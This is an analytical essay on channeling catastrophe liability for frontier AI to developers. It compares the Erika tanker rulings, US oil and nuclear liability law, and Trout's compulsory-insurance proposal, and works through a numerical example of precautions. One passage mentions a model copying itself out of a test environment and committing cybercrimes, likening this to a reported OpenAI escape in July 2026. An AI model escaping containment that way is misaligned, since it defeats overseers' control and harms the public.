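French prosecutors brought criminal charges under a 1983 law against accidental pollution, which applied to anyone who controlled the ship's management or movements. Victims in France can claim damages by joining a criminal trial. The French state, local authorities and environmental groups did so, which gave them access to the investigators' evidence about companies that the treaty protected.

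In January 2008 the Paris criminal court convicted RINA, Total, the owner's representative and the president of Panship. It fined the two men €75,000 each and the two companies €375,000 each, and held all four jointly and severally liable for about €192 million in damages. To hold them liable for damages, the court had to find that the treaty did not protect them. It read the treaty's list of protected parties narrowly, holding that the charterer was Total's subsidiary rather than Total itself, and that the other three did not perform services for the ship. Ordinary French tort law therefore applied. Total then voluntarily paid €171.3 million to most of the claimants, including the state.

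The Paris appeal court upheld the convictions in March 2010 and raised the damages to €203.8 million but, unlike the lower court, released Total from civil liability. It decided that Total was the real charterer and therefore on the protected list. The judges found that Total had broken its own vetting rules, but they were not convinced that its representative knew pollution would probably follow, so they treated the mistake as negligence. Total could not recover what it had already paid. The owner's representative was also on the list, but he lost his protection because he had cut back repairs to a ship he knew was in bad condition.

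The Cour de cassation reversed the ruling on Total on 25 September 2012, without disputing the facts. The appeal court had found that a proper and timely inspection would have shown that the Erika was unfit for Atlantic storms, that its class certificate had been renewed for only two months, and that it showed signs of more serious defects. Total's rules required a new inspection each year for a tanker of that age, and its previous inspector had judged the ship barely acceptable. The Cour de cassation held that these facts amounted to recklessness, and that Total's representative had "necessarily" been aware that pollution would probably result.

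The treaty requires knowledge, and the court's decisive legal step was to infer it from what a company that followed its own rules would have discovered. The inference is open to criticism because the treaty's words seem to require that the defendant actually knew of the danger, and a skipped inspection is at least as consistent with not knowing. The Institut Français de la Mer, a French maritime association, publicly regretted the ruling. But a test of actual knowledge would reward a charterer for not looking, and the court may have wanted to prevent that.

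The court applied the same reasoning to RINA. Unlike the lower courts, it accepted that a classification society could be on the protected list, but it found RINA reckless for renewing the certificate after a substandard inspection. The 2012 ruling had little practical effect because Total had already paid, and in 2011 Total, RINA, the insurer and the fund had reached a settlement dropping their claims against one another. The ruling matters because the wording of the immunity gave so little protection to two companies whose choices had put the ship to sea.

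In June 2008, the European Court of Justice had given claimants another way to recover cleanup costs from Total, which did not require proof of recklessness. In a case that the Breton coastal town of Mesquer brought against the company, it ruled that spilled oil washed up on a coast is waste, and that a national court may treat the seller of the oil, if it also chartered the ship, as the waste's producer. National law must make the producer pay for disposal if the compensation fund does not cover the cost, the treaties shield the owner and charterer, and the producer contributed to the risk, for example by its choice of ship.

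The Spanish Supreme Court made a similar ruling after the tanker Prestige broke up off Spain in 2002. It found that the captain had acted recklessly by sailing an overloaded 26-year-old ship in very poor condition, and refused to let him limit his liability. Chambers and Partners' *The Judgement of the Spanish Supreme Court on the Prestige Oil Spill* criticizes the decision. The French and Spanish courts both stretched the same exception after a disaster had cost far more than the compensation available under the treaty, though two cases don't prove a general tendency.

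### The American responsible party

The United States never joined these treaties. After the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which names a "responsible party" for each spill. For a ship, this is anyone who owns it, operates it or charters it with full control. Responsible parties are strictly, jointly and severally liable, usually up to a cap, and victims must normally present their claims to them first. If a claim is unsettled after 90 days, the victim can sue or turn to a federal trust fund, which is funded mostly by a tax on oil.

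This provides much of the simplicity of channeling without giving other parties immunity. The Act lets a responsible party seek contribution from them and allows states to impose further liability. A company like Total, which hired a ship for a voyage without taking control of it, would not normally be a responsible party, but it would not have general immunity either.

The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 shows how this works, since the Act also covers offshore wells. BP began paying claims within weeks, while lawyers spent years arguing about the other companies' share of the blame. In 2014 a federal judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. Halliburton agreed that year to pay about $1.1 billion to settle most of the claims against it. Victims could claim from BP first, and the contractors still faced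 liability. The drawback was a very large and expensive lawsuit, which exclusive liability would have shortened.

### A thinly funded owner and a well-funded developer

A shipowner whose only significant asset is an old tanker can lose little more than the tanker, and so has less reason to pay for repairs. Compulsory insurance solves this only up to the liability cap. In the Erika case, the owner's policy covered about 2.5% of the estimated damage, and victims depended on the international compensation fund. A law that channels liability to a company with so few assets therefore needs a second payer from the start.

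The largest frontier developers are much better able to pay than Tevere Shipping was. They could carry a large insurance policy and pay substantial claims from their own assets, so a moderately serious accident might never need a second layer. But a larger accident could still exceed what they can pay. In Ramakrishnan's example, the possible harm is 40 times the developer's assets, about the ratio of the Erika's damage to its insurance.

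An AI company could also deliberately limit its liability by training and releasing a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets, much as shipping groups put each vessel in a separate company so that one wreck cannot ruin the rest. To prevent this, a channeling law would need to extend the developer's liability to the parent company that funds and controls it. Small developers, and fine-tuners if the law counted them as developers, would have too few assets to cover a catastrophe even without such an arrangement.

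Judging by the oil fund, the users of a dangerous product can pay for the second layer of compensation. For AI, the equivalent would be an annual levy on companies that buy more than a certain amount of frontier model use. The levy would be easy to collect for closed models, because developers bill for use. It would miss open models, which anyone can download and run without buying anything from the developer. A levy on rented computing power would cover only some of that use.

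The oil fund's supplementary ceiling of roughly $1 billion is little more than 1% of what TEPCO has paid over Fukushima, so an AI fund would have to be many times larger. A levy based on volume would also repeat the oil fund's weakness, because a careless deployer would pay no more than a careful one unless the rate were higher for riskier uses, such as models that control physical equipment.

### The charterer and the deployer

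A deployer picks a model that someone else has trained, much as a charterer picks a ship that someone else owns and maintains, and both can choose badly to save money. The deployer usually has more control after choosing, so its carelessness is more likely to lie in how it uses the model. It may also be less able to spot a hidden defect, because nobody can yet inspect a model as directly as a surveyor can inspect a deck for rust. Outside testers of AI models are comparable to classification societies.

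Suppose Congress made the developer exclusively liable but copied the tanker treaty's exception. In the grid example, the software company prohibits any agent from controlling live switches unless it has passed a simulation within the past year. The company skips the simulation to meet a deadline, and the agent burns out the transformers. A court that followed the Cour de cassation would probably find the company reckless, because the simulation would have exposed the danger, while one that followed the Paris appeal judges would call the omission negligence and dismiss the claim.

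The deployer could not know in advance which it would face, so it might still want its own insurance, and channeling would lose part of its advantage. Deployers would also have an incentive not to write rules, because having none would leave less evidence against them. Regulators could reduce that problem by requiring the tests, which would produce evidence even where a company had no rules.

How hard courts would try to hold a deployer liable probably depends on who can pay the victims. Total was much richer than the Erika's owner, and the treaty's limit was far below the damage. Most deployers are poorer than the frontier developers whose models they use, so victims would gain little by suing deployers when the developer could cover the damage. In Japan, where the nuclear operator's liability was unlimited and the state financed its payments, judges left the reactor makers' immunity intact,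 although the 1961 Act also gave them no recklessness exception to apply.

The pressure to sue someone other than the developer would return if the developer ran out of money, or if the deployer were a large bank, a cloud company or a government contractor that had ignored clear warnings. The French claimants were also motivated by more than money. Local authorities and environmental groups won €4.3 million for damage to nature itself, for which the treaty pays only the cost of restoration, and the criminal case publicly established what Total and RINA had done wrong. Victims of an AI catastrophe might want the same from a deployer even after the developer had paid them in full.

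## A proposal to make frontier developers exclusively liable, with compulsory insurance

Cristian Trout, a researcher who now works in AI insurance, proposed nuclear-style channeling for frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Under the proposal, only the developer would be liable for a catastrophe its model causes. This liability would be strict and capped, and the law would require the developer to insure against it.

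Trout's proposal is ambiguous about whether victims could sue only the developer. He uses the treaties' word, "exclusive", but takes as his precedent the Price-Anderson Act, under which victims can also sue suppliers, and he doesn't discuss the difference. Most of his insurance argument applies under either system.

He wrote the 2024 paper as an independent researcher, with support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. By December 2025, when he developed the argument in a much longer article, he worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents. He says the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston initiative funded the article, and that his employer did not. He still has a professional interest in the idea that insurers make good regulators. But the law he favors would give the business to an insurer owned by the developers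 or to a pool of large insurers, and he argues against the broader requirement that would probably bring his employer more customers.

### Strict, capped and insured

Trout uses the term Critical AI Occurrences for events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. He suggests that a statute could identify them by the amount of money lost, a particular technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the people and property affected (such as critical infrastructure). He doesn't propose a figure for the losses. The grid accident would probably qualify based on both the money lost and the infrastructure affected.

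His main argument for strict liability is that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost. He cites research, including work by Miriam Buiten, Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, which finds that operators can do less to prevent accidents as an AI system becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than they do. He adds that a developer poses far more risk to the public than the public poses to the developer. The developer would keep a few defenses, such as a victim's failure to limit the damage, so a cold-store owner who left a working backup generator switched off could lose part of the claim.

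The argument that the developer can prevent accidents at the lowest cost is convincing when a hidden flaw in the model causes the accident, but much less so when the deployer's own decisions do. A software company can prevent an accident by refusing to give an agent control of live switches, even if it knows little about the model.

Trout defends the cap by pointing out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. If the law set the cap well above what the developer could pay and required insurance, the developer would have more at stake than it does now. He doubts that a cap much above, for example, $200 billion would make anyone more careful, though it might make companies reduce their activity. He also argues that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap.

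That last claim holds only if the law requires insurance for the whole liability. An insurer loses at most its policy limit, even if the developer's liability is higher. Japanese reactor operators, for example, have unlimited liability and still buy insurance. Insurers can therefore manage without a liability cap, though a cap protects the developer's shareholders and perhaps encourages them to invest.

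Trout gives four reasons for making insurance compulsory. First, a company that could not pay for the damage from a disaster has too little reason to avoid one or to insure against it. Second, the developers that pull ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. An annual premium makes these developers consider a cost they would otherwise ignore. Third, requiring every developer to buy insurance brings in both careful and careless companies, which spreads the risk and lowers the price. Finally, he expects insurers to model the risks, inspect developers as nuclear insurers inspect reactors, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

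Trout himself played down the first reason in 2025. He asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on their investors putting in more money. Their finances have since improved. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, while Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion. A $20 billion judgment is now less likely to bankrupt Anthropic, though a $200 billion one probably still would.

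### What exclusivity does for insurers

Trout discusses exclusivity only briefly in the 2024 paper, arguing that it reduces litigation and insurers' total exposure, and that lower exposure keeps premiums down and lets insurers commit more money to the industry.

The argument about insurers' exposure is stronger for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor has a known list of suppliers, but a frontier model may have thousands of deployers, each with its own liability policy, and one flaw could trigger many of those policies at once. If 2,000 deployers each carried $5 million of cover, insurers could owe $10 billion for a single flaw without having agreed to risk that much on one model. They would probably charge more or exclude AI from every policy. If only the developer could be liable, insurers could owe no more on liability policies than the limit of the developer's cover.

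But the cold-store owner may have its own property policy that pays for spoiled food, and its insurer would then take over the owner's claim against the developer. Exclusive liability does not limit insurers' exposure through victims' policies. Nuclear insurers avoid this exposure because ordinary household and business policies exclude nuclear accidents. To free as much capacity for AI as for nuclear accidents, insurers would have to exclude AI catastrophes from victims' own policies, which would leave victims dependent on the developer's insurance and assets.

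A shared insurance policy, like those covering American nuclear reactors, could also limit exposure without giving anyone immunity. The developer's policy would also cover its deployers, under a single shared limit.

In the 2025 article Trout adds that channeling would protect insurers. An insurer can be liable for doing serious safety work for a client badly, which discourages some insurers from offering it. Immunity would do little to weaken an insurer's incentive to be careful, because an insurer that recommended a useless test would still have to pay the resulting claims, up to its policy limit. A chip maker or deployer with the same immunity would pay nothing. However, a legislature could protect insurers' safety advice in a single clause and leave everyone else liable.

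Trout's larger claim is that clear liability pushes insurers towards preventing harm. A liability insurer can reduce its losses by making its clients safer or by helping them avoid paying. If victims must prove carelessness, helping clients avoid paying is often cheaper. For example, a client that keeps no record of a failed test is harder to sue. The incentives get worse if one insurer covers the whole industry, because courts tend to judge care by what other companies do. If one developer adopted a $50 million test and courts came to expect it, the insurer would have to pay claims against all the developers that had skipped it, so it might prefer that nobody adopted the test.

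Strict liability removes most of this problem because victims no longer have to prove carelessness, whereas exclusivity removes only the argument over which company should pay. Trout's reasoning therefore supports strict liability much more than exclusivity.

### Victims who are not customers

Trout's 2025 article concentrates on catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. He counts an accident as catastrophic if it is sudden and rare and does more than $100 million of damage. Developers already have a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, because customers can stop buying it, but people who aren't customers have no such leverage. One of his examples, a model that copies itself out of a test environment and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down, resembles the OpenAI escape of July 2026.

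He also thinks that competition leads developers to neglect research on rare disasters, because most of the benefits go to rivals and the public. As evidence he cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measures researchers' opinions and doesn't establish how much companies should spend, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

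A single accident can harm both customers and outsiders. In the grid example, the utilities bought the agent, so their burned-out transformers are a customer's loss, while the patients and the cold-store owner are outsiders. If exclusive liability covered only outsiders' losses, the utilities could still sue the software company and the cloud provider, and a court would still have to divide the fault. Channeling would then simplify only some of the lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act similarly excludes damage to the plant itself, which is why the owner of Three Mile Island could sue its reactor maker. Such an exclusion is an advantage for anyone who wants suppliers to remain accountable.

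### The cover on sale

The insurance that developers typically carried in 2025 wasn't designed for catastrophes. Trout lists three kinds of policy. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if a negligently built agent gives wrong information or makes an unauthorized transaction. General liability insurance may pay if an AI system inside a physical product injures someone. Some cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security hole. Few of these policies mention AI, so coverage can be disputed, although courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor.

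Trout thinks these policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single underlying error. The developer's insurance would therefore probably not cover the grid accident at all.

Insurers were starting to exclude AI from general policies and sell cover for it separately. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was introducing general liability exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. Armilla, Testudo, Munich Re and Trout's employer were among the companies offering dedicated AI insurance, but only for small and medium-sized accidents involving customers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) describes insurers trying out policies for chatbot errors.

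The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 15% of the $2 billion that Trout wants developers to carry.

### A policy that nobody sells

Trout contrasts two possible insurance laws. The first would require many developers and deployers to carry around $100 million each against all kinds of harm, and would let insurers choose what to exclude. He expects insurers to compete for this business, price it low and learn about the risk only as claims come in. He also expects them to exclude catastrophes and the law to achieve little.

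The law he prefers would apply only to a few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need insurance of about $2 billion or more, from an insurer with a high financial rating. The insurer could not exclude infrastructure failures, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or failures that spread among many deployed agents.

The proposal would bar developers from using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Large companies often own one, and Trout expects the biggest developers to insure themselves this way if the law allows it. A captive would bring no outside scrutiny because the developer would be insuring itself. Barring captives would also make the big developers share an insurer with smaller ones that cannot insure themselves.

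Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and the $500 million policy on an American reactor costs about 0.3%. Insurers charge for uncertainty as well as expected losses, so the AI price is not a forecast. If it reflected expected losses alone, it would imply that insurers expected to pay out the full limit every 10 to 17 years.

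He expects insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million, so the $2 billion policy has no market price. If the 6% to 10% rate did apply to it, each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. That is at most about 0.3% of Anthropic's reported revenue, too little to slow its releases much. The insurer's power would come from its ability to refuse cover, since a developer without a policy would be breaking the law.

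To create the missing supply of insurance, Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't, the government would make insurance companies form a pool called a joint underwriting association. He prefers a mutual because it returns surplus premiums to its members, can borrow their engineers and gives each of them a stake in the others' safety. Either insurer would probably have a monopoly, so it would benefit from its own safety research without competitors copying it.

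A mutual with so few members would be fragile. If five developers each paid 8% a year for $2 billion of cover, their combined premiums would be $800 million a year, and one full claim would consume two and a half years of premiums. The mutual would need reinsurance, a large reserve or the right to charge its members extra. The owners of about 95 American nuclear reactors share such extra charges, but here four companies would have to pay for a rival's accident.

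That might make them watch one another more closely. But Trout notes that a 1975 law forced American reactor owners to share accident costs, and that they set up an effective inspection body only after Three Mile Island. He concludes that a duty to pay later is a weaker motive than a premium due now. He has the same doubt about Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal to make the whole AI industry liable for any losses a developer cannot cover.

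Members of a mutual insurer could also share an interest in secrecy. Trout reports that other reactor owners pressed for the settlement that ended the Three Mile Island owner's suit against Babcock & Wilcox, because the trial was exposing damaging information about both companies. He uses this to show that the industry understood its reputation was shared, but it also shows that companies with a shared reputation may try to keep evidence out of court. If developers owned the only insurer and victims could sue only the developer, the same few companies would control both the money and the decision to settle.

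Even if it worked, a $2 billion policy would cover only about 2.5% of what TEPCO has paid over Fukushima, which is about the same share that the Erika's owner's insurance covered. For a disaster of that size, victims would depend on the developer's own assets and then on the state.

### What cyber insurance suggests

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff question this approach in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), drawing on the record of cyber insurance. As Trout reports their argument, insurers will find it very hard to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, and will base premiums on crude facts such as a company's size and the sector it sells to. Improving safety would then change a developer's premium very little. They also found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information about clients' security hidden, which reduces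 liability but increases the danger.

Trout accepts that pricing will be difficult but argues that a government agency would struggle too, since most of the expertise is inside the developers. He points out that insurers can require precautions without being able to price them. Cyber insurers made their customers use multi-factor authentication, for example, and an AI insurer could require defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. He adds that even a crude premium gives a company a reason to deploy more slowly if the premium rises with the scale of its operations. That seems right in principle, but a premium of 0.3% of revenue would be a weak incentive.

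He also argues that cyber insurers have priced the total risk fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, yet they paid out only 32.4% of that year's premiums in claims. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to normal. He attributes the jump mainly to the pandemic.

This record is weak evidence of how a catastrophe policy would perform. Cyber insurers stay profitable partly by excluding or tightly limiting catastrophes, as Trout acknowledges, and his mandate would forbid that. In his wider survey of insurance, which is more useful here, he finds that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have recognized, such as reactor accidents, and badly with those they haven't thought of, such as terrorism before September 2001 and business closures during the pandemic. He therefore wants the mandate to make insurers search for new threats systematically.

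The proposal is also weak on criminal misuse. Trout concedes that insurance can reduce accidents but cannot replace policing, and that insurers have more trouble reducing losses that criminals cause. Yet his mandate would cover biological and chemical attacks, which would usually involve a criminal. An insurer could check how well a developer's safeguards resist misuse, but it would have no influence over the attacker.

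Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about prices. If insurance makes frontier AI safer, it will probably do so through inspections and conditions of cover, which regulators could impose directly. Trout agrees that insurance cannot replace regulation, and he takes seriously the concern that it might discourage governments from developing their own expertise.

### Defining an AI catastrophe and choosing who pays

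Ha-Chi Tran, of the London School of Economics, expects disputes over which AI incidents would qualify for insurance and how liability should vary with severity. The nuclear treaties avoid most such disputes by listing the installations they cover, whereas Trout's category depends partly on how bad the accident was or could have been.

Suppose the damage threshold were $500 million. The cold-store owner could sue the software company for negligence if the grid accident cost $480 million, but the company would be immune if it cost $520 million. Deployers and suppliers would have reason to argue that the losses were above the threshold, while a careful developer might argue that they were below it, to escape strict liability. Victims might not know whom to sue until someone had added up the damage.

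Trout's definition also includes near misses, so it could cover ordinary accidents. If the agent burned out one transformer and did $2 million of damage, but could easily have blacked out several states, the event might qualify. The transformer's owner would then lose its claim against a careless deployer. An official could decide which events count, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactor accidents, but the Commission did not rule on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident until 1980.

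A law could avoid much of this by using categories that are clear from the start, such as any interruption of a power grid, and by using them to determine when strict liability applies rather than when immunity does. How an event is classified would then matter less, because victims could still sue everyone else.

Tran also questions which party should be liable. Nuclear operators are large companies that can carry the risk, whereas many businesses that build on AI models are small, especially in poorer countries. Because so many companies contribute to an AI system and their contributions are hard to trace, Tran considers the choice "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". Trout's version avoids part of this problem by making only a few frontier developers liable, who are much better able to pay than a startup.

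The proposal doesn't settle what happens once others have altered a model, and the 2024 paper does not discuss open release or fine-tuning. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's openly released Llama models. If a similar project caused a catastrophe, channeling would make Meta liable for harm from a product it had neither sold nor inspected, while the company that built it would owe nothing. A foreign court also might not apply the rule, because a US statute could not stop it from hearing a claim against an American cloud provider. Nuclear suppliers got protection abroad through treaties, but Tran thinks rivalry between the United States and China would make such an agreement on AI hard to reach.

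Tran objects to exclusivity itself because it lets negligent companies escape responsibility, a concern that Germany and Austria raised about the Paris Convention. The 2024 paper does not address this objection or discuss how immunity would affect the care taken by chip makers, cloud providers or data suppliers. Support for compulsory insurance doesn't imply support for immunity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for nuclear-style insurance in November 2025, according to the Financial Times. Gabriel Weil wants insurance to pay only after a developer has used up its own assets, so that the developer has as much as possible at stake.

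Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort for losses above the cap or beyond what the developer can pay, and would have it charge developers a premium based on their risk. Tran objects that public backing could leave taxpayers with the losses and companies with the profits, and that the case for such support is weaker for AI than for vaccines. Charging in advance answers part of this objection if the premium is high enough. But the government would have to set that premium for disasters that private insurers had already declined to price.

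## A worked accident with chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers and deployers

Suppliers and deployers that victims can't sue may still take care if the developer pays them to. Whether the developer does so depends mainly on how much it stands to lose and what contracts it can write. A hypothetical accident with round numbers illustrates this.

### The precautions and what they are worth

Suppose a failure of the grid agent would cost victims $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is then $100 million a year. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

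The 1% is the risk that remains after the developer's own safety work. Four other companies could each reduce it with one precaution. The cloud provider could monitor its machines for signs of theft or misuse of the model. The data supplier could check its data for tampering. The deployer, the software company that sells the agent to utilities, could have an employee approve each dangerous command. The chip maker could build safeguards against unauthorized use into its chips. For simplicity, the example assumes that each precaution prevents different accidents, so their effects add up.

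| Precaution | Yearly cost | Cut in the yearly chance | Value with $10bn at stake | Value with $5bn at stake | Value with $2bn at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud monitoring | $5m | 0.2 points | $20m | $10m | $4m |
| Data checks | $1m | 0.03 points | $3m | $1.5m | $0.6m |
| Human approval | $8m | 0.3 points | $30m | $15m | $6m |
| Chip safeguards | $30m | 0.2 points | $20m | $10m | $4m |

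Cloud monitoring costs $5 million and lowers the chance of the $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.8%, which prevents $20 million of expected harm. Data checks and human approval also prevent more harm than they cost. Together the three precautions cost $14 million and reduce the chance to 0.47%, which lowers the expected harm to $47 million. The expected yearly cost of accidents and precautions combined falls from $100 million to $61 million. The chip safeguards would cost $10 million more than the harm they prevent, so a good liability rule would not lead anyone to buy them.

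### A developer that can pay the whole $10 billion

Suppose only the developer is liable, its liability is strict, and it can pay every claim. The cloud provider owes victims nothing, so it has no reason of its own to spend $5 million on monitoring. But the monitoring would save the developer $20 million a year in expected damages, so both companies gain if the developer pays the provider between $5 million and $20 million for it. The developer can buy data checks and human approval in the same way, and it will turn down the chip safeguards. Channeling does no harm in this case, because the developer ends up with exactly the precautions worth having.

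This is an example of the Coase theorem, which holds that if people can bargain cheaply, they will reach the efficient result wherever the law places liability. Faure (2016), in *Attribution of Liability*, accepts that the theorem could apply to nuclear power and cites Trebilcock and Winter (1997), in *The economics of nuclear accident law*. If an operator can pass its liability by contract to the supplier of a defective part, the supplier again has a reason to avoid defects. But Faure thinks operators often can't do this, partly because the nuclear liability conventions leave little room for recourse, and he concludes that channeling is a poor way to prevent accidents.

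A rich developer might also act like a poorer one, taking less care because it expects a government rescue. Trout lists this effect, "charity hazard", among the things that distort a company's decisions. In this example, a developer that expected the state to pay half the damages would act as if it had $5 billion at stake and would still buy all three precautions. If it expected the state to pay four fifths, it would buy none.

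### A developer with only $2 billion

The same thing happens if the developer has too little money. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the standard analysis, that a company treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. A developer with $2 billion in assets values cloud monitoring at $4 million, less than the $5 million it costs. It values the data checks at $600,000 and human approval at $6 million, also below their cost.

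The developer therefore buys no precautions, and the immune suppliers and deployer have no reason to pay for them. The chance of an accident stays at 1%. Victims bear $80 million of the $100 million in expected yearly harm, and society is $39 million a year worse off than it needs to be.

A developer that could pay a fifth of the damages would still buy a cheaper precaution, such as one that cost a tenth of the harm it prevented. If it were richer, it would also buy the three precautions in the table, starting with cloud monitoring once it owned $2.5 billion, then human approval at about $2.7 billion and data checks at about $3.3 billion.

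Nuclear law, which also makes one party liable, had a similar shortage of money for victims. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, calculated that victims of a $7 billion accident in Belgium could have received only €429 million under the rules of the time, about a tenth of the damage. Today's higher limits would still leave most of the damage uncompensated.

Strict liability might seem to be part of the problem. Shavell and Ramakrishnan make the same argument for negligence, that a careful company can avoid liability. Suppose a court expected the developer to arrange all three precautions. The developer would buy them, because it could spend $14 million and owe nothing, or skip them and face an expected loss of $20 million (1% of $2 billion).

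But this result holds only if a careless developer pays for every accident. Courts normally make it pay only for accidents that the missing precautions would have prevented, which here have a 0.53% chance. Its expected loss is then $10.6 million, so it is again better off skipping the precautions. Victims of a careful developer would also receive nothing. So even in theory, negligence liability may not work well when the developer is poor.

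### Insurance priced by risk

Suppose instead that the law caps the developer's liability at $5 billion and requires it to insure the whole amount, as a scaled-up version of Trout's proposal might. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $50 million a year without the three precautions and $23.5 million with them. The developer can spend $14 million on the precautions to save $26.5 million in premiums, so it buys all three and rejects the chip safeguards, even though the insurance covers only half the harm.

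This policy has to be compulsory because the developer would not buy it voluntarily. If a company with $2 billion bought $10 billion of cover, four fifths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Shavell found that companies indifferent to risk buy no insurance in this position, and neither do risk-averse companies with few assets.

The insurer must also be able to see the precautions. If it charged $50 million regardless, the developer would get nothing for the $14 million it spends on them. Because the policy covers everything the developer could owe, it would also have less reason to take care than it had without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, likewise concludes that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens it when they can't. The developer's own safety work,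 which the example takes for granted, could deteriorate first.

Research on nuclear power gives some support for risk-based charges. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell examined the payments that American reactor owners would owe after an accident and found that charging each owner according to its reactor's risk would produce more safety than the equal payments the law required.

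An AI insurer would have a harder task, because it would need to know what the cloud provider, the data supplier and the software company were doing, and none of them would be its customer. Faure argues that channeling can make a risk harder to insure for this reason. The insurer has to pay for accidents that other companies cause, and liability gives those companies no reason to be careful. In the example, the insurer's expected payments would more than double if it failed to secure the precautions.

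The premium might also far exceed the expected payout. At Trout's rate of 6% to 10%, which insurers quoted for much smaller policies, it would be $300 million to $500 million a year. A company worth $2 billion could hardly pay that, so the insured developer here depends on an insurance market that doesn't exist yet.

### If the others are liable for the remaining $8 billion

The alternative to insurance is to drop channeling. Suppose the developer has $2 billion and no insurance, and the other four companies are jointly liable for the $8 billion it can't pay. If those companies have the money, victims recover everything. Whether anyone takes more care depends on how the companies divide the cost and whether they are liable only when careless.

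If all four are strictly liable and pay equal shares, each stands to lose $2 billion, just like the developer. The cloud provider would pay the full $5 million for its monitoring but get only a quarter of the benefit, so it would skip the monitoring. The data supplier and the software company would skip their precautions for the same reason. Ending channeling would then get the victims paid but would not prevent any accidents. Faure describes this weakness of strict liability with contribution, under which each company faces only part of the cost of an accident.

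The four companies could solve this by bargaining. With $8 billion at stake between them, monitoring is worth $16 million, data checks $2.4 million and human approval $24 million, so they would agree to all three. They would still reject the chip safeguards, which would be worth only $16 million to them. But the companies would have to agree on who pays for what, and the chip maker may have no contract with the software company and may not know it exists.

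A negligence rule would restore all three worthwhile precautions without such an agreement. Each company would have to pay the $8 billion only for accidents that it could have prevented at reasonable cost. The cloud provider would buy $5 million of monitoring to avoid an expected liability of $16 million. The data supplier would spend $1 million to avoid $2.4 million, and the software company would spend $8 million to avoid $24 million. The chip maker would owe nothing, because a reasonable company doesn't spend $30 million to prevent $20 million of harm.

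This works only if each company can afford to pay damages. A software company worth $50 million would value human approval at $150,000 a year, because it could lose at most 0.3% of $50 million a year on average. It would skip the precaution whether or not the law made it immune. Of the three companies, only the cloud provider would almost certainly be rich enough to respond to liability. On these numbers, channeling liability to a poor developer would mean losing the cloud monitoring. Whether the other two precautions would also be lost depends on how rich the data supplier and the deployer are.

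A negligence rule would also leave victims with only $2 billion after an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented. Strict joint liability avoids that, but Faure warns that it can make one solvent company pay for harm that others caused. If the cloud provider had to pay the whole $8 billion and could ensure only its own monitoring, the remaining 0.8% chance of an accident would cost it an average of $64 million a year. It could easily add that to the bill of a developer that spends billions of dollars a year, but it would probably refuse to serve one that spends $20 million, even if that developer's work was worth the risk.

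Holding the developer liable can also backfire. Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, modeled a bank that lends to a company too poor to pay for the harm it may cause. He found that making the bank liable can increase the number of accidents. The bank charges more to cover the risk, which leaves the borrower with less to lose, so the borrower takes less care.

A cloud provider could have the same effect on a developer, but the strength of the effect depends on the developer's assets. If the provider charged the $2 billion developer $64 million a year for the risk, the developer would have about 3% less to lose, which would hardly affect its decisions. If the developer had only $100 million, the provider would be liable for $9.9 billion and would have to charge about $79 million a year, most of the developer's money. Pitchford's objection is therefore serious for a poor enough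 developer.

His answer was partial liability for the lender, or an equivalent minimum capital requirement for the borrower. Partial liability would be enough here too. If the cloud provider were liable for the next $1.4 billion after the developer's $2 billion, the two would have $3.4 billion at stake between them. All three precautions would then be worth buying, provided the two companies could agree to buy them. In a later reply, *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a lender's wealth and bargaining power reduce the harmful effect. Cloud providers usually have both, which suggests the effect would be smaller for them.

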